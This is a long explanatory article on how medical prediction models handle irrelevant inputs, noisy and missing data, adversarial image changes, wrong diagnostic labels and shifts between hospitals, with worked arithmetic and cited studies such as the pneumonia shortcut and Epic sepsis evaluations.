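Trees handle irrelevant columns better than networks do because a tree picks one column for each split and rarely picks an irrelevant one. A network starts with a small random weight on every column and has to learn to ignore each irrelevant one. A plain network would also learn just as well if a patient's two blood pressure values were replaced with their sum and difference, suitably scaled, because its first layer takes weighted sums anyway. Grinsztajn and colleagues cite a 2004 proof by Andrew Ng that for any method unaffected by such changes, the number of training examples needed can grow in proportion to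 the number of irrelevant columns.

In a test that mixed all the columns of each dataset at random, the trees lost their advantage and fell behind the networks. In medicine, each column is usually a meaningful measurement by itself, such as age or haemoglobin, so the trees' preference for single columns helps them. Regression with a penalty on the squares of its weights shares the networks' weakness, while a penalty on the weights' absolute size avoids it by setting many of them to exactly zero.

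Pretraining has since removed most of this weakness, at least in some designs. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, added shuffled copies of columns to their test datasets. TabPFN's performance hardly changed, while that of an ordinary network fell. They were testing their own model, but Hu and Ghelichi (2026) found the same in *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning*. They simulated data in which only two columns mattered, and TabPFN's AUC stayed high as they increased the total from 4 columns to 512.

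Not every pretrained network is this tolerant. Zhao, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Alignment With Sparse Priors in Tabular Foundation Models*, added seven irrelevant columns for every real one in 42 datasets where the task was to predict a number. They measured R², the share of variation in the outcome that a model explains. R² typically fell by 0.001 for TabPFN v2 and by 0.071 for TabDPT, another pretrained network. TabDPT did worse on 40 of the 42 datasets.

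TabPFN v2 stores separate numbers for each cell of a table, so it can compare columns and give less weight to the useless ones, whereas TabDPT compresses each row as a whole. Because the two networks also learned from different data, Zhao and colleagues trained a small network of each type on identical simulated tasks. The cell-based network was much closer to the best possible predictions when only one column in 10 or 20 mattered, and the two were about equal when all of them did. This is good evidence that the design causes much of the difference between TabPFN v2 and TabDPT.

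Comparisons with trees need to distinguish a model's score on noisy data from how much noise lowers that score. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), which used 49 datasets, a condition labelled "noise_pad" lowered TabPFN's average score from 0.854 to 0.845 and that of boosted trees from 0.828 to 0.821. TabPFN still scored higher, but it had started ahead, and its score fell by at least as much.

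### The same damage for several methods

The most direct test of the traditional claim is to give a network, a decision tree and a regression the same damaged data. *The Effects of Data Quality on Machine Learning Performance* (Budach, Feuerpfeil and colleagues, 2022) did this with five kinds of model, including those three. None of its three datasets involved diagnosis; they covered credit applicants, telephone customers and the contraceptive choices of Indonesian women. The study measured performance by F1 score, averaged over the possible outcomes.

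When the researchers added noise only to the training data, the network did worst of all the models on the credit data. Its score fell by more than 10% with a small amount of noise, while the other models held up at first. On the telephone data, logistic regression was very stable up to a point and then deteriorated quickly. With noise only in the test data, all the models declined at roughly the same rate. These results are no evidence that networks tolerate noise unusually well. The network may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers left most settings at their defaults and apparently did not rescale its inputs, as networks usually require.

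Whether a neural network handles outliers, such as a misplaced decimal point, better than regression depends on its design. If someone types a troponin of 20 as 200, the MACS formula adds another 12 to the log-odds and the man's risk becomes practically 100%. A tree that splits at 14 gives the same result for both values. An S-shaped hidden unit also limits the damage, because its output hardly changes once the input is high enough. But many modern networks use units whose output keeps rising with the input. When Hollmann and colleagues multiplied 2% of all cells by random factors, the ordinary network performed worse and TabPFN did not. A statistician can protect a regression by capping extreme values or taking logarithms.

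The closest clinical test did not include a neural network. *FlagGAM* (Zhao and Welsch, 2026) compared a logistic regression with a boosted additive model, which learns a curve for each characteristic from many small trees. On a heart disease dataset, the regression's AUC fell from 0.865 to 0.763 with 50% of values missing, and to 0.812 with noise at the 50% level. The additive model's AUC fell less, from 0.895 to 0.837 with missing values and to 0.858 with noise. Nobody seems to have published a study that increases noise or missing data step by step for a neural network, a tree model and a regression on the same patients.

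### Missing values

Regressions and ordinary networks both need a number in place of every missing value, and a poorly chosen number can do more harm than the missing value itself. Budach and colleagues used placeholders outside the normal range, such as −1 for an unknown age. In a regression that adds 0.05 to the log-odds per year of age, recording a 62-year-old as −1 lowers the log-odds by 3.15, which divides the predicted odds of disease by about 23.

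Budach and colleagues found that such placeholders did limited harm when they appeared only in the training data. When they appeared only in the test data, the models did worse than a program that always predicts the most common outcome. The harm was smaller when both sets contained placeholders, probably because the models had then learned what the placeholder meant.

A better method is to set the missing value to zero and add a flag that says it is missing. The measurement then contributes

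w × value, if someone measured it, or v, if nobody did

and the computer learns v from the patients with gaps. TabPFN receives such a flag for every cell, and Prior Labs' simulated training tables also contain gaps. A regression can use the same flags. Many boosted-tree programs need no preparation, because at each split they learn which branch should take the patients without a value.

Missing values also limit accuracy. If the measurement with an AUC of 0.86 is missing at random in 20% of patients and there is no other information, the best possible AUC is about 0.82, because no method can recover the missing results. The limit is higher if other variables carry some of the same information.

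Studies of real and simulated records suggest that the amount of missing data and the way researchers fill the gaps often matter more than the model:

- In a diabetes study, *From raw data to actionable insights*, the positive predictive value of a single decision tree was 62% when the researchers dropped incomplete records and 77% when they predicted the missing values from the others. For logistic regression, the figures were 75% and 77%.
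- *Methods for Addressing Missingness in Electronic Health Record Data* used boosted trees to predict when patients could come off a ventilator. The amount of missing data affected the AUC more than the reason it was missing.
- *Comparison of missing data handling methods for variant pathogenicity predictors* classified gene variants as harmful or harmless with a random forest. Its score, a correlation between predicted and true class, fell from just under 0.85 with 30% of values missing to just over 0.75 with 70% missing. Filling every gap with the average did as well as more elaborate methods.

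In contrast, *Imputation and Missing Indicators for Handling Missing Longitudinal Data* simulated patients with repeated visits and found AUCs close to 0.75 whether 20% or 50% of the data were missing. Repeated visits may explain the difference, since a patient's earlier value is often a good substitute for a missing one.

In a prognosis study based on survey data with many missing values, *Leakage-Controlled and Survey-Weighted Machine Learning for Neonatal Mortality Risk Prediction*, boosted trees predicted newborn deaths better than a neural network or logistic regression did. The paper suggests the missing values as one reason, along with the rarity of deaths and the moderate size of the dataset. Without a more complete version of the data, we can't tell how much each contributed.

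### Images, ECGs and text

For images and signals, the kind of corruption determines how much of the loss of accuracy is avoidable. Blurring a mammogram can erase tiny specks of calcium that point to cancer, and then no reader can find them. Making the same mammogram slightly brighter removes no information, so a robust program should give the same answer. The same is true of rewording a case description without changing its meaning, so any loss in these two cases is avoidable. Adding up losses over several kinds of corruption mixes avoidable and unavoidable losses.

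Convolutional networks can learn to remove noise if the training data contain it. For example, a network could learn a filter that averages ten neighbouring samples of an ECG recorded at 500 samples a second. This would shrink random noise to about a third of its size. It would also completely cancel hum from European mains electricity, which at 50 cycles a second repeats every ten samples. But about 16% of the hum from American mains, at 60 cycles a second, would get through, as would almost all of the slow drift caused by the patient's breathing.

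The filter with weights −1, 0 and 1, which detects rising and falling voltages, instead removes nearly all of the drift but makes random noise 1.4 times as large. Training sets the balance between such filters according to the noise in the training recordings, so training only on clean traces does not teach a network to handle noisy ones.

Part of an ECG program's tolerance to noise may also come from cleaning the signal before it reaches the network. Combining about ten beats into one, as in the data that Riek and colleagues used, removes more than half of the random noise.

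Balendran and colleagues cite studies that tested models on images with shifts, rotation, changed brightness, blur and compression. Their review lists the disturbances researchers have studied but does not pool the losses in performance, so it gives no typical loss for images or ECGs. In the publications they reviewed, 27% of the combinations of model, data and disturbance involved noisy or altered inputs.

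GPT-4's results on Feldman and colleagues' 36 cases differed greatly between two prompts, which gives a rough idea of how much wording can matter for language models. Some of the difference may be due to chance, but a doctor would face that variation too.

### Changes chosen to mislead

An adversarial attack can reverse a network's diagnosis by deliberately altering an image in ways too small to see. Tolerance of random noise offers little protection against such attacks.

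A small 224 × 224 grey image has 50,176 pixels. Suppose that a logistic regression gives each pixel a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and that brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Changing every pixel's brightness by 0.01 would be barely visible.

- If each change is up or down at random, the effects mostly cancel. The log-odds typically shift by 0.01 × 0.01 × √50,176, or about 0.02, and a risk of 2% stays at 2%.
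- If every change follows the sign of that pixel's weight, all the effects add up. The log-odds rise by 0.01 × 0.01 × 50,176, or about 5, and the risk goes from 2% to about 75%.

The chosen change is 224 times as effective as random noise of the same strength. Random noise would typically have to be strong enough to wipe out the image before it shifted the risk as far. A model can therefore pass every test with random noise and still fail when the change is chosen.

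Deep networks are more complicated than this regression, but their output also changes almost linearly when the input changes very slightly, so similar arithmetic applies. Anyone with access to the network can use back-propagation to find the harmful direction for a particular image. Balendran and colleagues found studies of such attacks only on deep networks, mostly for images, and only one study altered clinical notes. Other methods are not necessarily immune, since the example above is a logistic regression.

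Deliberately chosen changes to the measurements are dangerous mainly when there are many inputs. In a table with 20 columns, such a change is at most about four and a half times as effective as a random one of the same size, so an attacker would have to alter the values by amounts that a doctor could notice.

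## What happens when the recorded diagnoses are wrong?

Errors in a patient's measurements affect the information a model receives about that patient. Errors in the recorded diagnosis, which researchers call the label, affect both training and testing. A wrong label in the training data may lead the model to learn a mistake, and one in the test data can make a correct answer count as an error.

### Where the errors come from

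Many studies take their labels from hospital records. Khademi, Tuttle and colleagues (2025), in *Beware the Little Foxes that Spoil the Vines*, list reasons why these labels can be wrong: doctors' notes are sometimes incomplete or ambiguous, the rules for assigning billing codes can be unclear, and programs that search the notes for diagnoses rarely reach 95% in both sensitivity and specificity.

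In *Label Accuracy in Electronic Health Records*, Germaine, O'Higgins and colleagues (2025) compared 37,651 pregnancy records at a Dublin maternity hospital with a list kept by the diabetes team, who added each woman when the laboratory confirmed gestational diabetes. Of the 4,159 gestational diabetes diagnoses in the records, 18.5% were not on the team's list. The records also lacked 14% of the 3,952 cases on the list.

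Large image datasets often get their labels from a program that reads radiology reports, and the best-known example is ChestX-ray14, with 112,120 chest X-rays. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), a radiologist re-examined a sample of the images and found that the share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10% to 30% lower than the dataset's documentation stated. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025) attribute such errors particularly to uncertain or negated wording in the reports, such as a statement that pneumonia "cannot be excluded".

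Experts also disagree with each other. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two consultant radiologists label 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports. The radiologists agreed fairly well on fluid around the lungs (kappa 0.67), but barely better than chance on atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung (0.15).

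Even unanimous experts can be wrong if the test they rely on misses the disease. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* reviews AI studies of inflammation at the tip of a tooth's root. It cites a study of human jaws in which readers of a single X-ray film found only 16% of the lesions visible under a microscope. Yet 34 of the 44 AI studies it reviews either used a reading of the same image the program analysed as the correct answer or did not make clear what they used. A program could agree perfectly with such readings and still miss most of the disease.

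### What a model learns from wrong labels

Suppose that a hospital's records identify 90% of ill patients and 95% of healthy ones, and that the errors are otherwise random. A patient with a true risk p then has a recorded risk of

0.90p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.85p

Errors in the recorded diagnoses can turn a true risk of 2% into 6.7% and a true risk of 50% into 47.5%, while leaving patients in the same order of risk. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) credits Menon and colleagues with the general result that training for the best AUC on labels with such errors leads to the same ranking as training on correct ones.

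The predicted risks are still wrong in a way that matters to doctors. No patient can have a recorded risk below 5%, so a model that learned these labels perfectly could never rule out disease at a threshold of 2%. This applies to both regression and neural networks. Random errors also weaken the signal, so both methods need more patients to learn the right ranking.

Errors that depend on the patient's characteristics can also change the ranking of patients by risk. Suppose a man and a woman have the same symptoms and the same 20% risk of infarction, but doctors record 90% of infarctions in men and only 60% in women. The recorded risks are then 18% and 12%, and a model trained on these records with a threshold of 15% will flag the man but not the woman. More data recorded the same way will bring the model's estimates closer to these distorted risks. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent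 Corruption* (2016) gives conditions under which such errors preserve the ranking, roughly that recorded risk still rises with true risk.

### Memorising the errors

Large networks can also memorise wrong labels. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, using ordinary photographs in ten categories. They replaced every training label with a random one, so the labels had no relation to the images. The network still matched all the random training labels, but its accuracy on new images was 9.8%, which is chance. With the true labels, the same design scored 86% to 89% on new images. Standard penalties on large weights did not stop most of the networks from memorising the random labels.

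Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) reported an apparently opposite result in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. A convolutional network still classified over 90% of new digits correctly. Accuracy fell to about 40% for a network with no hidden layer, which is close to a logistic regression. This is some of the best evidence for the traditional claim that neural networks tolerate bad data.

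Rolnick and colleagues' result depends on conditions that medical data seldom meet. They kept all their correctly labelled examples and only added randomly labelled ones. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed about 2,000 correct labels with ten random labels per correct one, and about 10,000 with 50. Their errors also depended only on the digit, not on how the image looked. With ten digits, random errors are spread over nine wrong answers, so the right answer remains the most common. A yes/no diagnosis has only one wrong answer, so if half the labels are wrong both for patients with the disease and for those without it, the labels carry no information about the diagnosis.

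The two findings fit together because networks often learn simple patterns before they fit the noise, as *Memorization in image classification* (2026) notes. Stopping training early can therefore help. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary network on images of bowel tissue in nine classes, with a 50% rate of random label errors. Its accuracy was 93.8% at its best point in training but had dropped to 52.3% by the end.

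Researchers can't use the test results to decide when to stop training, but deciding with a separate set of equally mislabelled images worked nearly as well (93.0% accuracy). Early stopping helped less when the errors depended on the image, with tissue more likely to get the label of something it resembled. The best accuracy at the same error rate was then only 76.6%.

### Do networks suffer more than other methods?

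Few medical studies have trained several kinds of model on the same wrong labels, and their results don't show that neural networks handle the errors better. Germaine and colleagues trained four models to predict gestational diabetes from data collected at about 12 weeks of pregnancy, before the usual time of diagnosis. They trained each model once on labels from the hospital's records and once on labels confirmed against the diabetes team's list, then tested both versions on confirmed labels.

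| Model | AUC, trained on hospital records | AUC, trained on confirmed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.817 | 0.817 |
| Random forest | 0.797 | 0.801 |
| Boosted trees | 0.780 | 0.782 |
| Additive model with learned curves | 0.818 | 0.816 |

The errors hardly mattered, but only about 3.5% of the labels were wrong, and the comparison didn't include a neural network. *AI-Enabled Digital Phenotyping for Personalized Risk Stratification in Internet Gaming Disorder*, a simulation of gaming addiction, didn't include one either. With 5% of labels wrong, regression, a random forest and boosted trees had average AUCs of 0.904, 0.894 and 0.888, with overlapping intervals.

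*Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* tested a neural network and a random forest on a task that is only loosely diagnostic, sorting genetic sequences by virus. The random forest's predictions began to change when about 75% of the training labels were wrong. The network's predictions changed at a much lower share of wrong labels and swung between two viruses for no apparent reason. This is weak evidence against the traditional claim that neural networks are robust to noise, since it comes from one network on one task.

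### How a perfect test can look poor

Wrong labels in the test data can do more damage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the records have the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (95%) as before. The records list 90 of the ill patients as ill, along with 45 healthy ones. A perfect classifier flags only 90 of these 135 people, so its sensitivity appears to be 67%.

The rarer the disease, the worse this gets, because there are more healthy people to mislabel. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated a perfect model and labels that a language model had extracted from reports. With 10% of patients ill, and labels that caught every case but had a specificity of 90%, the model's apparent sensitivity was about 53%. (The paper's abstract gives the specificity as 95%, but the calculation works only with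 90%.)

There is a similar formula for the AUC. Let a be the share of recorded positives who are actually healthy, and b the share of recorded negatives who are actually ill. Pick one recorded positive and one recorded negative at random. There are three possibilities:

- Both labels are right, with probability (1 − a)(1 − b). The model ranks the pair correctly with a probability equal to its true AUC.
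- Both labels are wrong, with probability ab. The model then gets credit only when it ranks the pair incorrectly, with probability 1 − AUC.
- One label is wrong, so both patients are ill or both are healthy. The model gets credit half the time.

Adding these up gives

AUC′ = 0.5 + (1 − a − b)(AUC − 0.5)

which is equivalent to a formula in *Learning Only from Relevant Keywords and Unlabeled Documents* (2019). In the example, a is 45/135, or 33%, and b is 10/865, or about 1%. A true AUC of 0.90 appears as 0.76, and even a perfect model gets only 0.83.

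The formula assumes that the model scores mislabelled healthy patients like other healthy patients. In the Dublin data, about 16% of the recorded diagnoses were wrong outside 2020, when the pandemic disrupted testing. By the formula, the regression's AUC should have fallen from 0.817 to about 0.76 on the hospital's own labels, but it fell only to 0.814. The mislabelled women must therefore have had risk factors much like those of real cases. Some may really have had diabetes, since the team's list can also contain mistakes. Average precision still fell from 0.450 to 0.395.

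### When the worse method wins

Random errors shrink the difference between two methods without changing its direction. In the example, AUCs of 0.90 and 0.87 appear as 0.76 and 0.74. The gap is a third smaller, so a study needs more than twice as many patients to detect it. Some of the ties between networks and regression on patient records may therefore hide real differences, which could favor either method.

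When recording errors are more common in some kinds of patient than in others, the less accurate model can appear to be the better one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have a blocked artery, 60 with ST elevation on the ECG and 40 without. A hospital diagnoses by ST elevation alone, so it records the 60, misses the 40, and wrongly records 20 healthy people whose ST segment is harmlessly raised. Model A copies the hospital's rule. Model B finds 55 of the 60 and 30 of the 40, and wrongly flags 5 of the 20. Measured against the hospital's records, A makes no errors and B makes 50, although A actually misdiagnoses 60 patients and B only 20.

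| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: blocked arteries found | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Truth: false alarms | 20 of 900 | 5 of 900 |
| Hospital's records: "blocked arteries" found | 80 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| Hospital's records: "false alarms" | 0 of 920 | 30 of 920 |

Model B is better on both counts but looks worse on both when judged against the recorded diagnoses. So it mattered that Lindow and colleagues tested Queen of Hearts against diagnoses based on angiograms and troponin. *TRIAGE*, a set of proposals for assessing medical AI, warns of the same effect between groups of patients, where a model can look accurate because it reproduces the bias of past diagnoses.

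Fytas and colleagues found that the ranking of networks on real X-rays could change greatly depending on the labels used. They compared networks using two sets of labels for the same 650 patients, one from radiologists who saw only the images and one from radiologists who read only the reports. Of the findings marked positive on the images, 59% were negative according to the reports. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, the network that ranked first on the image labels ranked 13th on the report labels. For fluid around the lungs, where the two sets of labels agreed better, the rankings were almost the same.

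The radiologists who wrote the reports knew the patient's history, so the report labels are not simply wrong. The two sets of labels measure somewhat different things. Some networks also had similar AUCs, so small changes could move them several places in the ranking. Still, a hospital choosing a program to detect consolidation would have picked a different one depending on which labels it used.

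A program can appear more accurate than it is when the diagnoses used to test it share a source of error with it. Results from a tuberculosis review may indicate the size of this effect. *A systematic review of the diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-based computer programs* reports a median AUC of 0.88 in studies that compared X-ray software with human readers and 0.77 in studies that used laboratory tests for the bacterium. The difference was not statistically significant, and the two medians come from different studies, so other differences between those studies may explain it.

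*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that on average at least 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten widely used general test sets, and correcting them did not change how the models ranked. But that error rate is much lower than the rate of disagreement on chest X-rays.

### What helps

Using several expert readers removes some errors. If three readers each err in 10% of cases, independently, their majority is wrong in only 2.8%. Errors that all three share remain, such as missing a lesion that does not show on the film. If specialists split 60 to 40 on every case, an expert as good as the rest will match the majority only 60% of the time, while a coin flip would match it 50% of the time. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that when the answers are this uncertain, a test may not be able to tell an expert from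 someone labelling at random.

Relabelling the test set is usually the best use of limited expert time. The Dublin results suggest why, since the wrong labels did little harm in training but distorted the evaluation. Relabelling is feasible on a fairly large scale. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* describes radiologists reviewing about 37,000 images, and in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks* (Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues, 2023) dermatologists checked six sets of skin images.

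*Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* proposes checking the most doubtful labels first, which corrected more errors for the same effort than checking at random. This method can bias a comparison between models if one of them is used to pick the doubtful cases, because reviewers would then correct the wrong labels that differ from its predictions and leave the wrong labels that match them.

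Researchers who know how accurate their labels are can correct the results by calculation. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, gives formulas for this. Applied to the 135 recorded positives and 865 recorded negatives above, they recover the 100 patients who are really ill:

(135 × 0.95 + 865 × 0.95 − 865) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 100

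However, correcting sensitivity and specificity this way works only if the test and the labels do not tend to make the same mistakes.

Training methods designed for noisy labels have been disappointing on real medical labelling errors. Ma, Hou and colleagues used ten of them to train models on eye photographs labelled by community health workers, then tested the models against an expert consensus. With the stopping point chosen without using the test set, ordinary training reached 59.4% accuracy and beat all ten. On a second set of eye photographs, two methods beat ordinary training, by about 0.3 percentage points or less. On chest X-rays, six beat it, but the best reached only 39.4% accuracy.

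Several of these methods discard examples that are hard for the network to fit, assuming that their labels are probably wrong. But examples of rare diseases are also hard to fit. On a set of skin images, one method discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes and then recognised no cases of either.

A method that works on average may still fail individual patients. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (2025) trained logistic regressions and neural networks on data in which 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels were wrong. Training that allowed for the errors could make either kind of model robust across the population, but the wrong labels still caused both to make mistakes for individuals.

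## Does accuracy survive in another hospital or a later year?

Most of the results so far come from patients much like those the models were trained on. The infarction network found 91% of infarctions in its first test set but only 52% at a second centre. The general cause of such drops is called distribution shift, a difference in patients or equipment between a model's training and its use. How much harm a shift does, and how easily a hospital can correct for it, depends on what has changed.

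### What can change between hospitals

Sometimes only the mix of patients changes, and each finding still means the same thing. Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have a true risk of 5% and the other half 50%, and that a model gives everyone exactly the right risk. Its AUC is 0.78. A second hospital sees only patients whom a family doctor already suspects of having the disease, half with a risk of 20% and half with 40%. The model is still right about everyone, but its AUC falls to 0.62 because the patients are harder to tell apart. A lower AUC at another hospital therefore does not prove that a model has got worse. Real models are imperfect, though, and a new mix can include kinds of patient that were rare in training. A regression extends its straight line to them, a tree gives them the risk of the nearest group, and a network with many weights may predict almost any risk.

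The disease can also be more or less common. Suppose that ill patients look alike at both hospitals, and so do healthy ones, but 10% of patients are ill at the first and 2% at the second. By Bayes' rule, every patient's odds are then lower by the same factor:

(0.02 / 0.98) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 0.18

When the model predicts a 50% risk, the patient's actual risk is 16%. The model overestimates every patient's risk, like a troponin machine that always reads too high, but its AUC is unchanged. Subtracting 1.7 from the log-odds of each prediction corrects the risks.

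*New clinical prediction model for early recognition of sepsis* comes close to this pattern. Sepsis is organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection, and the model was meant for family doctors. Its developers tested it on 440 patients at a Dutch teaching hospital, 37% of whom had sepsis. The AUC was 0.84, but 1.5 times as many patients had sepsis as the model predicted. The difference in how common sepsis was may not fully explain this gap, because the hospital's patients had been diagnosed under an older definition of sepsis.

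The most awkward kind of shift is a change in equipment or recording habits, because it alters what the data mean. At one New York hospital, the emergency department's X-ray machines stored images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. A model that has learned to associate white patches with pneumonia could make serious errors on such images. Applying the same correction to every patient's predicted risk would not fix these errors, because the model would also rank the patients in the wrong order.

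### The networks that recognised the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks on chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They kept a fifth of the patients at each for testing and used 3,807 X-rays from Indiana University's hospitals as an outside test. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% at Indiana. Mount Sinai's patients were sicker, and the program that labelled its images from radiology reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

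| Training images | AUC, new images from the training hospitals | AUC, the other training hospital | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals had by far the highest AUC, 0.931, but that figure is misleading. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone, about the same as the networks trained on one hospital. The combined figure is higher because it also compares patients across hospitals. If you pick one patient with pneumonia and one without from the combined test set, then in roughly three out of four pairs the one with pneumonia is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. Knowing the hospital is enough to rank such a pair correctly. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images,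 gave an AUC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the hospital where an X-ray was taken, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai. One strong clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left or right, but the network did not need it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Another network separated Mount Sinai's ward patients from its emergency patients without error in 6,254 images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). A model built for one hospital could therefore still use where an X-ray was taken as a clue to pneumonia.

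Shortcut learning means relying on a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it. To show that it does harm, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each of two hospitals. All five had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and differed only in how the cases were divided between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC, training hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
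|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on new images from the hospitals it was trained on. In Indiana, every network trained on an unbalanced set did worse than the one trained on the balanced set. I find this the most convincing part of the study, though Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each figure in the last column is uncertain by about nine points either way. The experiment also suggests an easy precaution, choosing training images so that the disease is equally common at every source.

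### COVID-19 and the marks outside the lungs

In 2020 many researchers announced networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They had often taken the images of ill patients from one collection and those of healthy patients from another, so every difference between the collections also separated the ill from the healthy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, recreated such a dataset, with COVID-19 images from an online collection assembled largely from figures in scientific papers and the other images from the NIH. For a second, seemingly better dataset, they took both groups from the Valencia region of Spain.

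DeGrave and colleagues report that networks trained on the first dataset had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on the Spanish images. When the training and test datasets were swapped, the AUC fell from 0.995 to 0.70. The Spanish images of ill and healthy patients came from different periods and partly from different hospitals, so the second dataset also had shortcuts.

The researchers then looked for the shortcuts, using maps of the pixels that most influenced the output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often the image corners, the diaphragm or the letters that mark left and right. When the researchers swapped the side markers between an image of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it, the log-odds for the patient without COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01. This raised the predicted risk from about one in a million to 50%. Swapping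 random patches of the same size typically changed the output much less. This is a single pair of images, but it shows that a side marker could strongly affect the prediction.

Simpler models also did worse outside their training sources. DeGrave and colleagues tested a smaller convolutional network and a logistic regression that used 1,024 general image features a network had learned from ordinary photographs. Their AUCs ranged from 0.75 to 0.93 on images from the training sources and from 0.49, no better than chance, to 0.70 on images from other sources.

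How people collect images affects whether a network can diagnose patients from an irrelevant property, such as sharpness or contrast. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested four real collections with networks that could each respond to only one such property. If a network like this can separate ill from healthy patients, the property is a shortcut. Sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a public dataset that computer scientists had put together, but neither was in the three collections that medical professionals had curated.

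Testing at another hospital can still miss a shortcut that works at every hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors treat it with a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube. It would then do well on archived images from any hospital but fail on untreated patients in the emergency department, who still need the diagnosis.

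The COVID-19 networks probably affected few patients. According to the Allen School (2021), the University of Washington computer science school where DeGrave's team worked, at least one had reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors used it for diagnosis.

### A regression in hundreds of hospitals

The best-known failure outside the laboratory involved the Epic Sepsis Model, which is a penalized logistic regression, not a neural network. Epic, which sells medical record software, built it to warn staff which inpatients are developing sepsis, a task between diagnosis and prognosis. Hundreds of American hospitals had installed it.

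Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, about 7% of which involved sepsis. The review *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports that the model had an AUC of 0.63, a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% in their study. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Staff would have had to respond to about eight alerts for each real case, and the model would still have missed two thirds of the cases. An alert raised a patient's probability of sepsis only from 7% to 12%.

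Results differed at other hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than chance) to 0.83 (good) in outside tests of this first version. Some of that variation may come from how researchers score a model that updates its prediction throughout a hospital stay. Many use each patient's highest score. If that includes scores from after a doctor has ordered antibiotics, the model gets credit for flagging sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

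A model can also become less accurate over time. In April 2020 the Michigan hospital switched off the alerts because COVID-19 patients had set off so many false ones (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Fever and fast breathing had been fairly good evidence of bacterial sepsis, but within weeks they had become much weaker evidence.

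Epic has since released a second version. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* followed 227,091 stays in four American health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. That is a large improvement on 0.63, but the hospitals were different, so the new version may not account for all of it. The positive predictive value was still low and there were still many alerts. Performance varied so much between institutions that the paper advises each hospital to test the model on its own patients.

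### Moving several methods at once

None of this shows whether neural networks lose more accuracy than regression in a new setting, because that requires training several methods on the same patients and testing them on the same new ones. Van der Ploeg, Nieboer and Steyerberg (2016) did this on a large scale for prognosis in *Modern modeling techniques had limited external validity in predicting mortality from traumatic brain injury*. They predicted death within six months, using 15 datasets with a total of 11,026 patients. They trained each method on one dataset and tested it on the other 14, then repeated this for every dataset and for three sets of patient characteristics.

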